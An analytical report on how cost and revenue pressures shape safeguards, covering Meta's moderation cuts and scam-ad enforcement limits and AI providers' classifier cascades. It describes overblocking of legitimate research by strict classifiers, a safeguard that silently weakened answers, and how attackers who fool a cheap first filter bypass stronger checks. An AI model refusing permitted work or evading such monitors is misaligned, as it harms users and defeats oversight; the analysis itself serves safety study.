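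Both accounts could be true. The average error rate can fall while the system gets worse at handling languages with few speakers or unusual political disputes, and the remaining mistakes become harder to fix. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, but it has not said how accurate they are in each language. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* notes that past moderation failures in poorer countries have ended in offline persecution, and that the 8,000 job cuts Meta announced in May 2026 included staff who worked on platform integrity.

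Several mistakes in the fall of 2026 drew attention to the replacement of reviewers, but it isn't clear that this caused them. On October 17 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. A Meta spokesman first attributed the suspension to unusually heavy activity on the account. The next day he said that the company's security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts, which is different from judging what a post says. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, though the count may have grown partly because more people had heard of the group.

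In Brazil, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign accused Meta of restricting his posts before the October election, and the electoral court ordered the company to treat both candidates equally. Meta blamed technical errors but, facing a possible fine of about $98,000 a day, brought people back into the process. Wallace reports that its remedies included a promise that a person would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours.

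### How much of this was about money?

Musk gave cost as a reason for the layoffs at X, saying in November 2022 that the company was losing more than $4 million a day. But he also objected to moderating legal speech, so he might have cut some of these jobs even if the company had been profitable. The losses better explain the speed of the cuts than his decisions to let banned users return and rewrite the rules on hate.

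Meta is a better test of whether a rich company protects its safeguards, and the result is discouraging. Its looser enforcement in 2025 had political causes. With revenue of $201 billion that year, it could have afforded to keep its contractors in 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* cites the Financial Times as saying that automation is expected to save Meta billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the reason and says the models do better work.

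Language models can be both cheaper and better than human reviewers, so Meta's test results can't establish its motive. The jobs it chose to cut are better evidence. If models outperform people at routine reviews, a company that cared only about quality would still replace the reviewers, but it would keep or add people to check the models and hear appeals. Meta promised in March that people would keep a key role in appeals over disabled accounts. If the employees are right that users now struggle to reach anyone who can correct a mistake, Meta has probably cut costs further than better technology can justify.

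### How far the record applies to AI providers

An AI provider can train its model to refuse harmful requests and can check each answer before anyone reads it, whereas a social platform has to find harmful posts among the hundreds of billions that its users write each quarter. Checking also adds proportionally less to an AI provider's costs. Hosting one more post costs a platform almost nothing, so running a language model over it may cost more than everything else the platform does with it. An AI provider already pays for a lot of computing to produce each answer, so a check adds a small percentage.

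But an AI provider that cut back its automated monitoring could not expect user reports to make up for it. When Meta stopped searching for less serious violations, its users could still report them. In a conversation with an AI model, the only person who sees a dangerous answer is often the one who asked for it, so there is nobody else to report it. The closest comparison is X's direct messages, where X had no automated detection and identified 18 hateful messages in 16 months, all through user reports.

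Outsiders would also have trouble noticing the effects of similar cuts at an AI company. Hickey and colleagues could study X because its posts are public, but X changed its policies and cut off their access to the data partway through. Nobody outside an AI company can draw a random sample of its users' conversations, so a 50% rise in successful attempts to get help with fraud might never show up in a published study. For the rarest and worst kinds of misuse, such as getting help with a weapon, even the company would see too few cases to measure a trend.

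AI companies also have different financial incentives from social platforms. A hateful post can bring a platform advertising revenue, at least until advertisers object. A harmful answer uses computing power that the AI company pays for, so if the user is on a free plan, the company saves money by refusing before the model starts to write. But a paying business that has built a product on a model may lose sales when the provider wrongly blocks a request or suspends its account, and it can complain to a sales representative or switch to a competitor. Instagram users whose accounts are wrongly suspended have much less influence. AI companies therefore have a stronger reason than Meta to fix wrongful blocks quickly and to raise their thresholds for blocking.

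Social platforms and AI providers also employ different mixes of people. X kept most of its 2,613 contract moderators, and Meta can now replace many of its contractors with software. AI providers have always used software for routine checks, so they have fewer routine moderation jobs to cut. More of their safety staff are engineers who update classifiers and investigators who work on difficult cases. At X, the number of safety engineers fell by 80%, and their absence would have been the hardest for users to notice.

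## What happens when a safeguard would reduce revenue?

The layoffs at X and Meta reduced the cost of running safeguards. A safeguard can also reduce revenue by blocking paying customers. The best evidence of how a large company handles this comes from Meta's advertising business, which loses income whenever it bans a scammer who buys ads on Facebook or Instagram.

In late 2025 Reuters published several articles that drew on leaked documents from Meta's finance, legal, safety and other teams. *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, from the Pulitzer Prizes, reprints the articles. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams."

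### What Meta earned from scam ads

Late in 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. Another document put annual income from "higher risk" scam ads, which show clear signs of fraud, at about $7 billion.

Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it covered many legitimate ads. He said Meta had made it to check its planned spending on enforcement, and had then spent the money. He declined to give a corrected figure, but Rima Amin, a Meta security policy manager, gave one at a London conference in early 2026. She said "real scams" might have brought in 3% to 4% of 2024 revenue, according to The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads ‘might’ have accounted for* (2026). That is $5 billion to $7 billion, close to what the documents give for the riskiest ads alone.

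### Limits on enforcement

Meta's automated systems estimate the probability that each advertiser is committing fraud. The company banned an advertiser only if that probability was at least 95%. It charged suspected advertisers below that threshold more in ad auctions, a measure it called "penalty bids". Meta would then sell fewer scam ads but earn more from each one. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in tests scam reports fell and total ad revenue fell slightly.

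Meta was more lenient with advertisers that spent more. A small advertiser could be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" stayed open after more than 500 strikes.

According to a document from February 2025, Meta's team for vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue in the first half of that year, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Revenue lost by mistakenly blocking honest advertisers counted toward the limit.

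Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He has some support from Meta's target of reducing the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025. That drop of 2.8 percentage points is nearly 19 times the 0.15% figure, so it would have been hard to achieve under a strict limit on all enforcement. But the limit may have covered only one team, and that team's manager evidently took it seriously. Even by Amin's estimate, 0.15% of revenue is no more than a twentieth of what Meta earned from scams.

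Safety staff had faced a different limit in 2023. Meta was putting so many resources into virtual reality and AI that it ordered them to restrict their use of its computers and just "keep the lights on". Meta had also laid off everyone on a team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands. Stone acknowledged the layoffs but said the company had since substantially increased the number of people working on scam ads.

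### The China team

China blocks Facebook, but Chinese companies spent more than $18 billion in 2024 on Meta ads aimed at people in other countries. Meta calculated that about 19% of this money came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special enforcement team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024. If no other ads replaced the lost ones, this cut would have reduced Meta's revenue by about $1.8 billion a year, or just over 1%.

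The team then had to pause its work. A document from late 2024 attributes the pause to an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", meaning Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Meta disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies. By mid-2025, banned ads had risen again, to about 16% of Meta's revenue from China.

Reuters could not determine exactly how Zuckerberg was involved. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary, that Zuckerberg did not order its disbanding, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to "redouble efforts" against scams everywhere, including in China. Stone also said Meta had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners in 18 months. Stone says in Lazarus (2025), *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*, that the teams had doubled their target for reducing fraud.

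A shift in focus from one country to the whole world could be reasonable, but in February 2025 Meta's managers gave up on bringing Chinese ads into line with those from other countries and settled for keeping China's share of global harm where it was. Stone said this let Meta concentrate on the most serious harms.

In a smaller case from May 2025, staff found 800 accounts that had brought in $28 million in one month from ads that broke Meta's rules. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the big-spending Chinese partners that controlled the accounts. A colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing only accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month of that revenue, and wanted to check first that the ad growth staff wouldn't object. Stone said the numbers in the document weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

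### Are there fewer scams now?

Meta's main reply is that its efforts are working. Stone said in November 2025 that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Meta reports that it removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone complained.

Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* questions whether the fall in reports is good evidence. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudulent messages, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. Those reports concerned messages, not ads, but users who get no response may stop reporting both. The number of removals is also hard to interpret, because it rises both when enforcement improves and when scammers submit more ads. A random sample of the ads that users see, like the samples Meta uses to measure violent content, would be better evidence.

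### When a ban saves the company money

A simple model shows why a company might tolerate customers it strongly suspects of abuse. Suppose an account is abusive with probability *p*. Keeping the account earns the company *m*, but costs it *L* in penalties if the account is abusive. On average, keeping the account is worth *m* − *pL*, and banning it is worth nothing. A company that counts only its own money therefore bans the account when *p* is greater than *m*/*L*.

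An account might earn a company $1,000 but bring a $5,000 penalty if it turned out to be abusive. On profit alone, the company should ban the account only if the chance of abuse is above 20%. At 30%, the expected penalty is $1,500, so the company should ban it. At 10%, the expected penalty is only $500, so the company makes more by keeping it.

| Earnings if kept (*m*) | Penalty if abusive and kept (*L*) | The company bans when the chance of abuse is above |
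|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $5,000 | 20% |
| $1,000 | $10,000 | 10% |
| $500 | $5,000 | 10% |
| $1,000 | $1,050 | 95% |
| $1,000 | $800 | Never |

Doubling the penalty has the same effect on the threshold as halving the earnings. In the last row, the penalty is smaller than the earnings, so the company would keep even an account it knew to be criminal.

Meta's figures seem to fit the last row. The company expected penalties of up to $1 billion over scam ads, but the ads with the highest legal risk earned it $3.5 billion every six months. A document from November 2024 said this income almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". According to the same document, Meta's leaders decided to act only when regulation was imminent, though Stone denied that this was company policy. The $3.5 billion is revenue, not profit, but it exceeds the expected penalties by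 enough that the distinction probably doesn't matter.

A settlement also tends to be a single payment covering years of conduct. One more scammer barely changes the amount, so a company faces almost no added penalty for keeping any one scammer's account.

Meta did ban many advertisers, so fines can't have been its only concern. The 95% threshold might also reflect a fear of banning honest businesses, but it is very high even for that purpose. A company weighing wrongful bans against missed scammers would choose 95% only if it considered one wrongful ban as bad as 19 missed scammers.

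### Higher penalties in Taiwan and Europe

Meta rushed to verify advertisers in Taiwan when the penalty for not doing so went up. Taiwan had ordered large platforms to verify all advertisers' identities, and its regulators told Meta it would be fined $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's total profits in Taiwan, so even leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying.

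Taiwan's digital ministry says investment scam ads fell by 96% and ads impersonating people by 94%. In Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore, verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29%. The ministry's figures cover particular kinds of scam over a longer period, and Taiwan had also built an AI system to scan Meta's ads, so the larger declines can't be attributed to verification alone.

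The chance of getting caught matters as much as the size of the fine. If each scam ad earned Meta $500 and Taiwan caught them all, Meta's threshold would be below 0.3%. If Taiwan caught one in a hundred, the average penalty per scam ad would be $1,800 and the threshold would rise to about 28%.

A company can therefore protect its income by making abuse harder for regulators to find. In Japan, Meta's staff worked out which searches people used to find scams in its public ad library, ran them repeatedly, and deleted the fraudulent ads that came up. Internal documents described the aim as making such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Stone said this was not misleading because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as the library. Japan did not go on to require verification.

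Meta estimated that verifying advertisers everywhere would cost about $2 billion, and that it could also lose up to 4.8% of its revenue, or nearly $8 billion based on 2024 sales, from advertisers it would have to block. It decided to verify them all only if lawmakers required it. When it blocked ads in Taiwan, it recovered much of the lost revenue because its systems showed those ads more often in other countries. But Meta also estimated that a proposal to make it liable for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost up to $9.3 billion, which is close to its upper estimate for verifying everyone.

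Meta has since expanded verification voluntarily. By early 2026, verified advertisers supplied 70% of its ad revenue, up from 55% in 2024, and it wants to reach 90% by the end of the year. According to The Record, Meta says it isn't aiming for 100% because verification works best as part of a "multi-layered, risk-based approach".

Meta may have underestimated its penalties. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) preliminarily concluded that the company had failed to protect users from scam ads. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide revenue, or about $12 billion on Meta's 2025 sales, which is twelve times the highest penalty estimated in the leaked document. The findings are not yet final. Meta "firmly" rejects them, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*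 (2026).

Rhode Island sued Meta in October, seeking a penalty for each violation and the return of Meta's profits from the ads (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). Those demands would change both sides of the calculation by taking back the earnings and adding a fine. A California county had already sued in May, citing the revenue guardrails. Miami Herald's *California county sues Meta over scam ads* quotes Meta's response that the Reuters reporting "distorts our motives".

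The US cases may depend on Section 230, a law that shields online companies from liability for much of what their users post. The Consumer Federation of America, which is also suing, argues in MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) that the law does not give Meta sweeping immunity. If the courts disagree, the penalty for keeping a scammer could stay close to zero in much of the United States.

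### A paying customer of an AI company

An AI company faces the same decision when a paying account seems to be using its model for fraud. Suppose the account pays $10,000 a year and the company's gross margin is 85%, so the company earns $8,500 from it. If the company keeps a fraudster, there is a 1 in 20 chance that someone traces the harm back to the company, which would cost it $500,000. The expected cost of keeping a fraudster is then $25,000, so the company is better off financially banning the account when the chance of fraud is above 34%. If the chance of someone tracing the harm is only 1 in 100, the expected cost falls to $5,000, and the company has no financial reason to ban the account even if it is certain of the fraud.

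The second case may be more realistic for many kinds of misuse, because outsiders rarely see what users ask a model to do.

Thin margins make this problem smaller. If the gross margin fell to 40%, the account would earn the company only $4,000 and the threshold would drop from 34% to 16%. In a computing shortage, *m* may be close to zero because the company can sell the capacity to someone else. For free users, *m* may be negative, so a company that cared only about money would ban them on slight suspicion unless it hoped they would subscribe later. Profit pressure is strongest in decisions about large, profitable customers, especially at a company that needs to show investors rapid growth.

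There is no evidence that an AI company has set a limit like Meta's 0.15% of revenue. The same limit would have let Anthropic give up about $26 million of its $17.0 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Customers later found to be breaking Anthropic's rules or terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue, which would be at least $850 million for that quarter.

An AI company also has options short of a ban. Switching a suspected user to a weaker model keeps most of the income and, unlike a penalty bid, limits what that user can do.

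Higher penalties may not change a company's behavior if it can pass the cost on to its customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to its AI to other firms. When the provider becomes liable for accidents, it can raise its fees to cover the cost, and everyone's investment in safety stays the same. In the threshold model, the threshold doesn't change if the penalty doubles and the company raises prices enough to double its earnings per account. Competition would make such a large price increase difficult.

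### Reputation, staff and victims

The threshold model leaves out reputation, which probably explains many of Meta's bans. Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) argues that scams "undermine trust in our entire advertising ecosystem". Rob Leathern, who used to run Meta's business integrity operations, makes a similar point to Lazarus, that when people stop trusting ads, the ads work less well for every advertiser.

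But a company's concern for its reputation protects some victims better than others. In 2022 Meta classed scam ads in general as a "low severity" problem and told staff to focus mainly on scammers who impersonated celebrities or major brands. Those scams risked upsetting advertisers and public figures, who could hurt Meta's business more than an ordinary user who had lost money. An AI company might likewise react faster to misuse that embarrasses a large customer than to fraud against strangers.

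Employees' own values matter too, but staff can draw attention to a bad account without having the power to close it. One Meta employee began circulating a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints about scams, and colleagues praised it. Reuters checked five accounts named in one of these reports and found two still running more than six months later. Meta removed those two after Reuters asked about them.

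The largest omission is the harm to other people. Meta's safety staff estimated that its platforms played a part in about a third of successful scams in the United States, and Lazarus links these to more than $50 billion in consumer losses. Almost none of those losses appear in Meta's accounts unless a court or regulator makes the company pay.

*Disinformation, Stochastic Harm, and Costly Effort* (2021) calculates how large a penalty would correct this. If a platform is liable for every harmful event, however careful it was, it will take the right amount of care only if the fine equals the full cost of the harm to society. If regulators catch only one case in ten, the fine has to be ten times that cost. According to the paper, such a rule would probably not work for disinformation, because individuals commit the harmful acts and the platform is only loosely connected to them. An AI company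 could defend itself on the same grounds when a customer uses its model to commit a crime, particularly if the customer might have been able to commit it without the model.

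## Are automatic classifiers now cheap enough to be safe from cuts?

Meta's fraud controls were expensive mainly because they drove away advertisers. The first classifiers that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with weapons also used a lot of computing, so weakening them would have saved money even if no customer noticed. The computing cost has since fallen by about 95%. But classifiers can still cost a company sales, and the best-documented cases of a company loosening them followed customer complaints.

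### From 23.7% to about 1%

Anthropic introduced its constitutional classifiers in 2025 to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language that allow, for example, help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled toxic chemicals. Anthropic used AI models to write training examples based on these rules, then trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers. Anthropic reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computing by 23.7% and led to refusals of an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

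The next version was more expensive. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the single classifier that replaced the pair used 50% more computing.

Anthropic then built a cascade from a small classifier and a large one. The small classifier costs a third as much to run, reads every exchange, and passes about 10% of them to the large one. If running the large classifier once costs 1 unit, the average cost per exchange is:

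1/3 + (0.10 × 1) ≈ 0.43 units

The cascade costs 0.43 units, compared with 1 unit for running the large classifier on everything, a saving of 57%. (Switching to a newer, more efficient model for the large classifier saved even more, about two-thirds.) The small classifier accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43 units, or 77%, because it has to read everything. Any further large saving had to come from the small classifier.

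Anthropic replaced it with a probe. As a model processes each token, it produces thousands of internal numbers, called activations, which it normally uses once and discards. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. It smooths this score over neighboring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it.

For an open model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, tested probes on prompts about biological weapons and found that a probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main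 model.

In the finished system, the large classifier runs only on exchanges that the probe flags as suspicious. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight, and blocks the exchange if the combined score is high enough. This works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

During a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges. If the probe costs almost nothing to run, the average cost is 0.055 units, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43 units. Anthropic also measured an eightfold saving.

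The table compares the four systems. The overhead column multiplies the original 23.7% by each system's relative cost, so it is only approximate.

| System | Computing (older pair = 100) | Implied overhead | High-risk attacks found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 23.7% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for whole exchanges | 150 | 36% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
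| Small classifier, then large | 28 | 7% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 0.8% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

### Is the cheaper system weaker?

Anthropic tested each system by paying outsiders to attack it. Participants looked for a single method that would get a protected model to answer eight questions about weapons. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an answer from a model with no safeguards. Anthropic classed an attack as high-risk if it worked on more than five of the eight questions.

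Participants found 0.019 high-risk attacks per thousand attempts against the older pair and 0.005 against the new system with the probe. Nobody found a method that got the new system to answer all eight questions, despite more than 1,700 hours of trying.

The cheaper system is probably at least as strong as the old one, but the evidence that it is stronger is weak because its rate is based on a single successful attack. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk attacks on average. If each attempt is independent, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time even if the new system were no better. Some attackers are also stronger than paid volunteers. Experts working outside the program, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found an attack that got answers to all eight questions from the cascade that had no probe, which none of the volunteers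 did.

Little of the drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% came from the new design. Anthropic rebuilt the older pair for this comparison, and the rebuilt pair refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The cascade without a probe refused less than the final system. The refusal rate depends heavily on the threshold a company sets. For the first three systems, Anthropic chose thresholds that would flag about 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations.

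### OpenAI's more expensive check

OpenAI's slower check, Safety Reasoner, judges content against a written policy. OpenAI trained it by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts. Staff can rewrite the policy without retraining the model, so they can respond quickly to a new kind of misuse. But the reasoning takes a lot of computing. OpenAI said in October 2025 that safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches.

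This percentage is a share of all the computing, including the safety checks, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's. If the total is 100 units and safety reasoning takes 16, everything else takes 84, so the overhead is 16 ÷ 84, or about 19%. That is close to the overhead of Anthropic's first classifiers.

OpenAI's figure also covers more than Anthropic's 1% does. It is a peak for new launches, when OpenAI deliberately applies strict policies. The Safety Reasoner covers subjects such as biology and self-harm, and it checks images and videos repeatedly while OpenAI's models are generating them. Anthropic's 1% covers only text about weapons.

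An overhead of 19% is large enough to attract attention when a company wants to save money. OpenAI adjusts its policies after a launch but gave no figure for how much computing the checks use by then. Using less computing need not make the checks worse, because OpenAI found that ordinary classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the open version of its reasoning model. Once a policy has settled, the company could train a cheaper classifier to apply it, but it could also save money by sending fewer exchanges to the Safety Reasoner.

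### What the overhead does to profit

Suppose a company earns $100 in revenue, spends $40 on serving customers, and makes a profit of $8 before it pays for any classifiers.

| Overhead | Cost of the classifiers | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $8.00 profit |
| 23.7% | $9.48 | $1.48 loss |
| 19% | $7.60 | $0.40 profit |
| 1% | $0.40 | $7.60 profit |

In this example, Anthropic's first classifiers would turn the profit into a loss, so the company would have a strong reason to switch them off. The new ones would take only 5% of the profit, which would give the company very little reason to do so.

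Anthropic is in a more comfortable position. For every $100 of revenue, it spends about $15 on serving, the old classifier overhead would cost $3.56, and the new one would cost 15 cents.

A company could also save money by raising the probe's threshold, so that fewer exchanges reach the large classifier. If the share that reach it fell from 5.5% to 2%, the overhead would fall from 1% to about 0.4%. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, so this would save it about $15 million, or more if it was short of computers and could sell the freed capacity. That is about 0.1% of its revenue for the period, which is a poor reason to let more weapons requests through.

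### What the 1% leaves out

Anthropic calculated the 1% overhead for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, a large and expensive model. The same classifier adds a bigger percentage to the cost of a smaller model. If the protected model costs the same to run as the large classifier, and 5.5% of exchanges reach that classifier, the overhead is about 5.5%. Companies often give free users their smaller models, so the safeguards could add the largest percentage to the cost of serving the users who bring in the least revenue.

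The cost also depends on how many subjects the classifiers cover. According to Anthropic's post on its cybersecurity safeguards, its cybersecurity classifiers don't cover fraud and scams, and separate classifiers block some of the excluded topics. If every subject needed its own classifier at 1% overhead, covering ten subjects would add 10% overhead.

In practice the computing might increase much less. *PGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a single add-on that reads a model's activations and scores them for 29 kinds of risk at once. It reduced a 122-billion-parameter model's output speed by 0.8% to 2.3%. Running a second large model as a guard instead raised the cost of serving to as much as 2.7 times normal. The add-on can also save some computing by allowing the company to stop harmful answers early. Of the harmful answers it detected, it flagged 86% within the first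 tenth of the text.

False positives are harder to keep low as a company adds classifiers for more subjects. If each of ten classifiers wrongly blocks 0.05% of requests, and they rarely block the same ones, together they wrongly block about 0.5%.

The overhead also excludes the cost of engineers. A probe reads the activations of one model, so engineers have to train and test a new probe for each new model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards in the month before it launched Claude Fable 5, its most capable model for general use at the time. As at X, the software would keep running if those engineers left, but it would not keep up with new models and attacks.

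Low overhead also doesn't guarantee that a company runs its classifiers on all its traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for these chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in a risk report published in August. The gap continued for months after Anthropic had described its system with 1% overhead, so computing costs probably don't fully explain it.

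### Cheap filters that miss new attacks

Some filters that are cheap to run give little protection. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 defenses on six open models. One of the cheapest was a rule that rejects prompts whose wording is statistically unusual. On five of the six models, it lowered the acceptance rate for unsafe requests by one percentage point or less, while rejecting many ordinary requests. The most effective defense, which has the model check a request for harmful intent before answering, lowered that rate to between 0% and 8.5%, but on one model it refused more than half of a set of harmless prompts that sounded sensitive.

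A filter can also do well in tests and fail when attackers change their approach. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared simple classifiers that run on ordinary processors with language models that need expensive AI chips. The simple classifiers judge a prompt mostly by which words or strings of letters it contains and how often. Majhi and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses attacks or raises false alarms.

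Majhi and colleagues found that the best simple classifier came within one percentage point of a language model, at about a fifth of the cost, on attacks from the same collections as the training examples. When they then trained the classifiers on four collections of attacks and tested them on five others, every simple classifier scored below about 0.43. The simple classifiers had learned little or nothing about words missing from the training examples, so they labelled most of the new attacks as harmless.

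This is a serious problem for a cascade, which relies on the cheap filter to pass doubtful prompts to a stronger model. In the test, the simple classifiers labeled 72% of the unfamiliar attacks as harmless with high confidence, so those attacks would never have reached the stronger model. Adjusting the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the filter assigns high confidence to these wrong labels. Even when the researchers sent 20% of the unfamiliar prompts to a stronger model, the score rose only from 0.435 to 0.573.

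A cascade generally can't catch more attacks than its cheap filter flags. Suppose the filter sends 95 of every 100 attacks to an expensive classifier, which detects 95% of them. The system catches about 90. A perfect classifier would raise the total only to 95, because the other five would never reach it. *PGuard* reports this limit in practice. Adding an expensive reviewer behind the cheap add-on reduced false alarms but caught no additional attacks.

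Anthropic's probe should cope better with unfamiliar wording than a word counter, because it uses the main model's interpretation of the text. Its good results against human attackers support this. But Cunningham and colleagues warned that a weak first filter is an easier target, because attackers who fool it can keep a prompt away from the stronger classifier. A company that keeps both but neglects the cheap filter can therefore lose much of its protection.

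### What refusals cost

At today's overheads, even a small loss of customers can cost a company more than the computing for a classifier. In the example with $100 of revenue, a classifier with 1% overhead costs 40 cents. If its mistakes drive away customers who bring in 1% of revenue, the company loses $1 in sales and saves 40 cents in serving costs, so its profit falls by 60 cents. If the company has already paid for the computers under a long contract, its profit falls by the full dollar.

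Fable 5 shows how common refusals of harmless requests can become. Anthropic launched it in June 2026 with a wide "safety margin", meaning that its classifiers deliberately block requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The January system, which covered only weapons, had refused 0.05% of requests. Even at 20 requests per session, that rate would affect only about 1% of sessions.

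Many of the blocked users were doing legitimate work. The cybersecurity classifiers were meant to block penetration testing, in which a company hires experts to break into its own systems, because Anthropic couldn't yet verify who was asking. They also blocked a large fraction of less risky work, such as looking for software flaws that other models can already find. In biology, Anthropic blocked almost everything. Blocked users normally got an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal, but people who pay for the best model may not find that good enough.

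Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. He gave no figures, and his company may benefit when customers use several providers. Still, his users can switch easily, so they are the customers a strict classifier is most likely to drive away.

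### Classifiers loosened after complaints

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that Fable 5's biology safeguards now switched requests to a weaker model about 85% less often in its tests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that overblocking had become a running joke before the change, and that some users said harmless requests had stopped their work partway through a task.

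There is a good case that this was an improvement rather than a concession. Anthropic had said from the beginning that the block was broader than necessary, and explains that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it developed a more precise classifier. The new version still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional drug researchers remain shut out. Anthropic also says it checked that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research requests. However, the announcement gives no figure for how many harmful requests the old and new versions miss.

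A few weeks later, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, it said that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The release also cut some prices and added privacy options for businesses, and Axios described it as a set of measures to retain customers. Investors widely expected Anthropic to file for its stock market listing that month, which gave the company another reason to please customers. However, it had told Axios in June that it planned to relax its initially conservative safeguards over time.

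Anthropic also changed a less familiar safeguard. Fable 5 originally detected requests related to developing advanced language models and made its answers less useful without telling the user. In June, after what the blogger Simon Willison called "a huge outcry", Anthropic apologized and said it would visibly switch flagged users to a weaker model. This made the safeguard more transparent, but not necessarily weaker. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals completely.

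Commercial pressure can also favor stricter classifiers. On June 12, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government restricted access to it because Amazon researchers had bypassed its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew the model for everyone until July 1. It trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and accepted that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding. Losing some coding customers over these false flags would cost Anthropic much less than being unable to sell Fable 5.

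Anthropic says that even after the September changes, Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers are more likely to trigger than those of the less capable Opus 5, because Fable 5.1's greater abilities call for a wider margin. By keeping them stricter, the company accepted the risk of annoying some customers in the month before it filed to go public. The classifiers' computing costs gave it little reason at the time to make them either stricter or looser.

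## What happened when Anthropic required customers' logs to be kept?

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it required every business using the model to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. Businesses with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements had to turn retention on or do without the model. Twelve weeks later, Anthropic began exempting many of them.

Storing logs costs far less than the early classifiers did. A business that processes a billion tokens a day produces about 4 gigabytes of text daily, or 120 gigabytes over 30 days. At 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing those 120 gigabytes would cost $2.40 a month. Analyzing the logs costs more, but Anthropic's main risk was that customers would reject the rule and buy something else.

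### What a single conversation hides

In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Students and system administrators ask questions like these every day, but together they may amount to a plan for a break-in.

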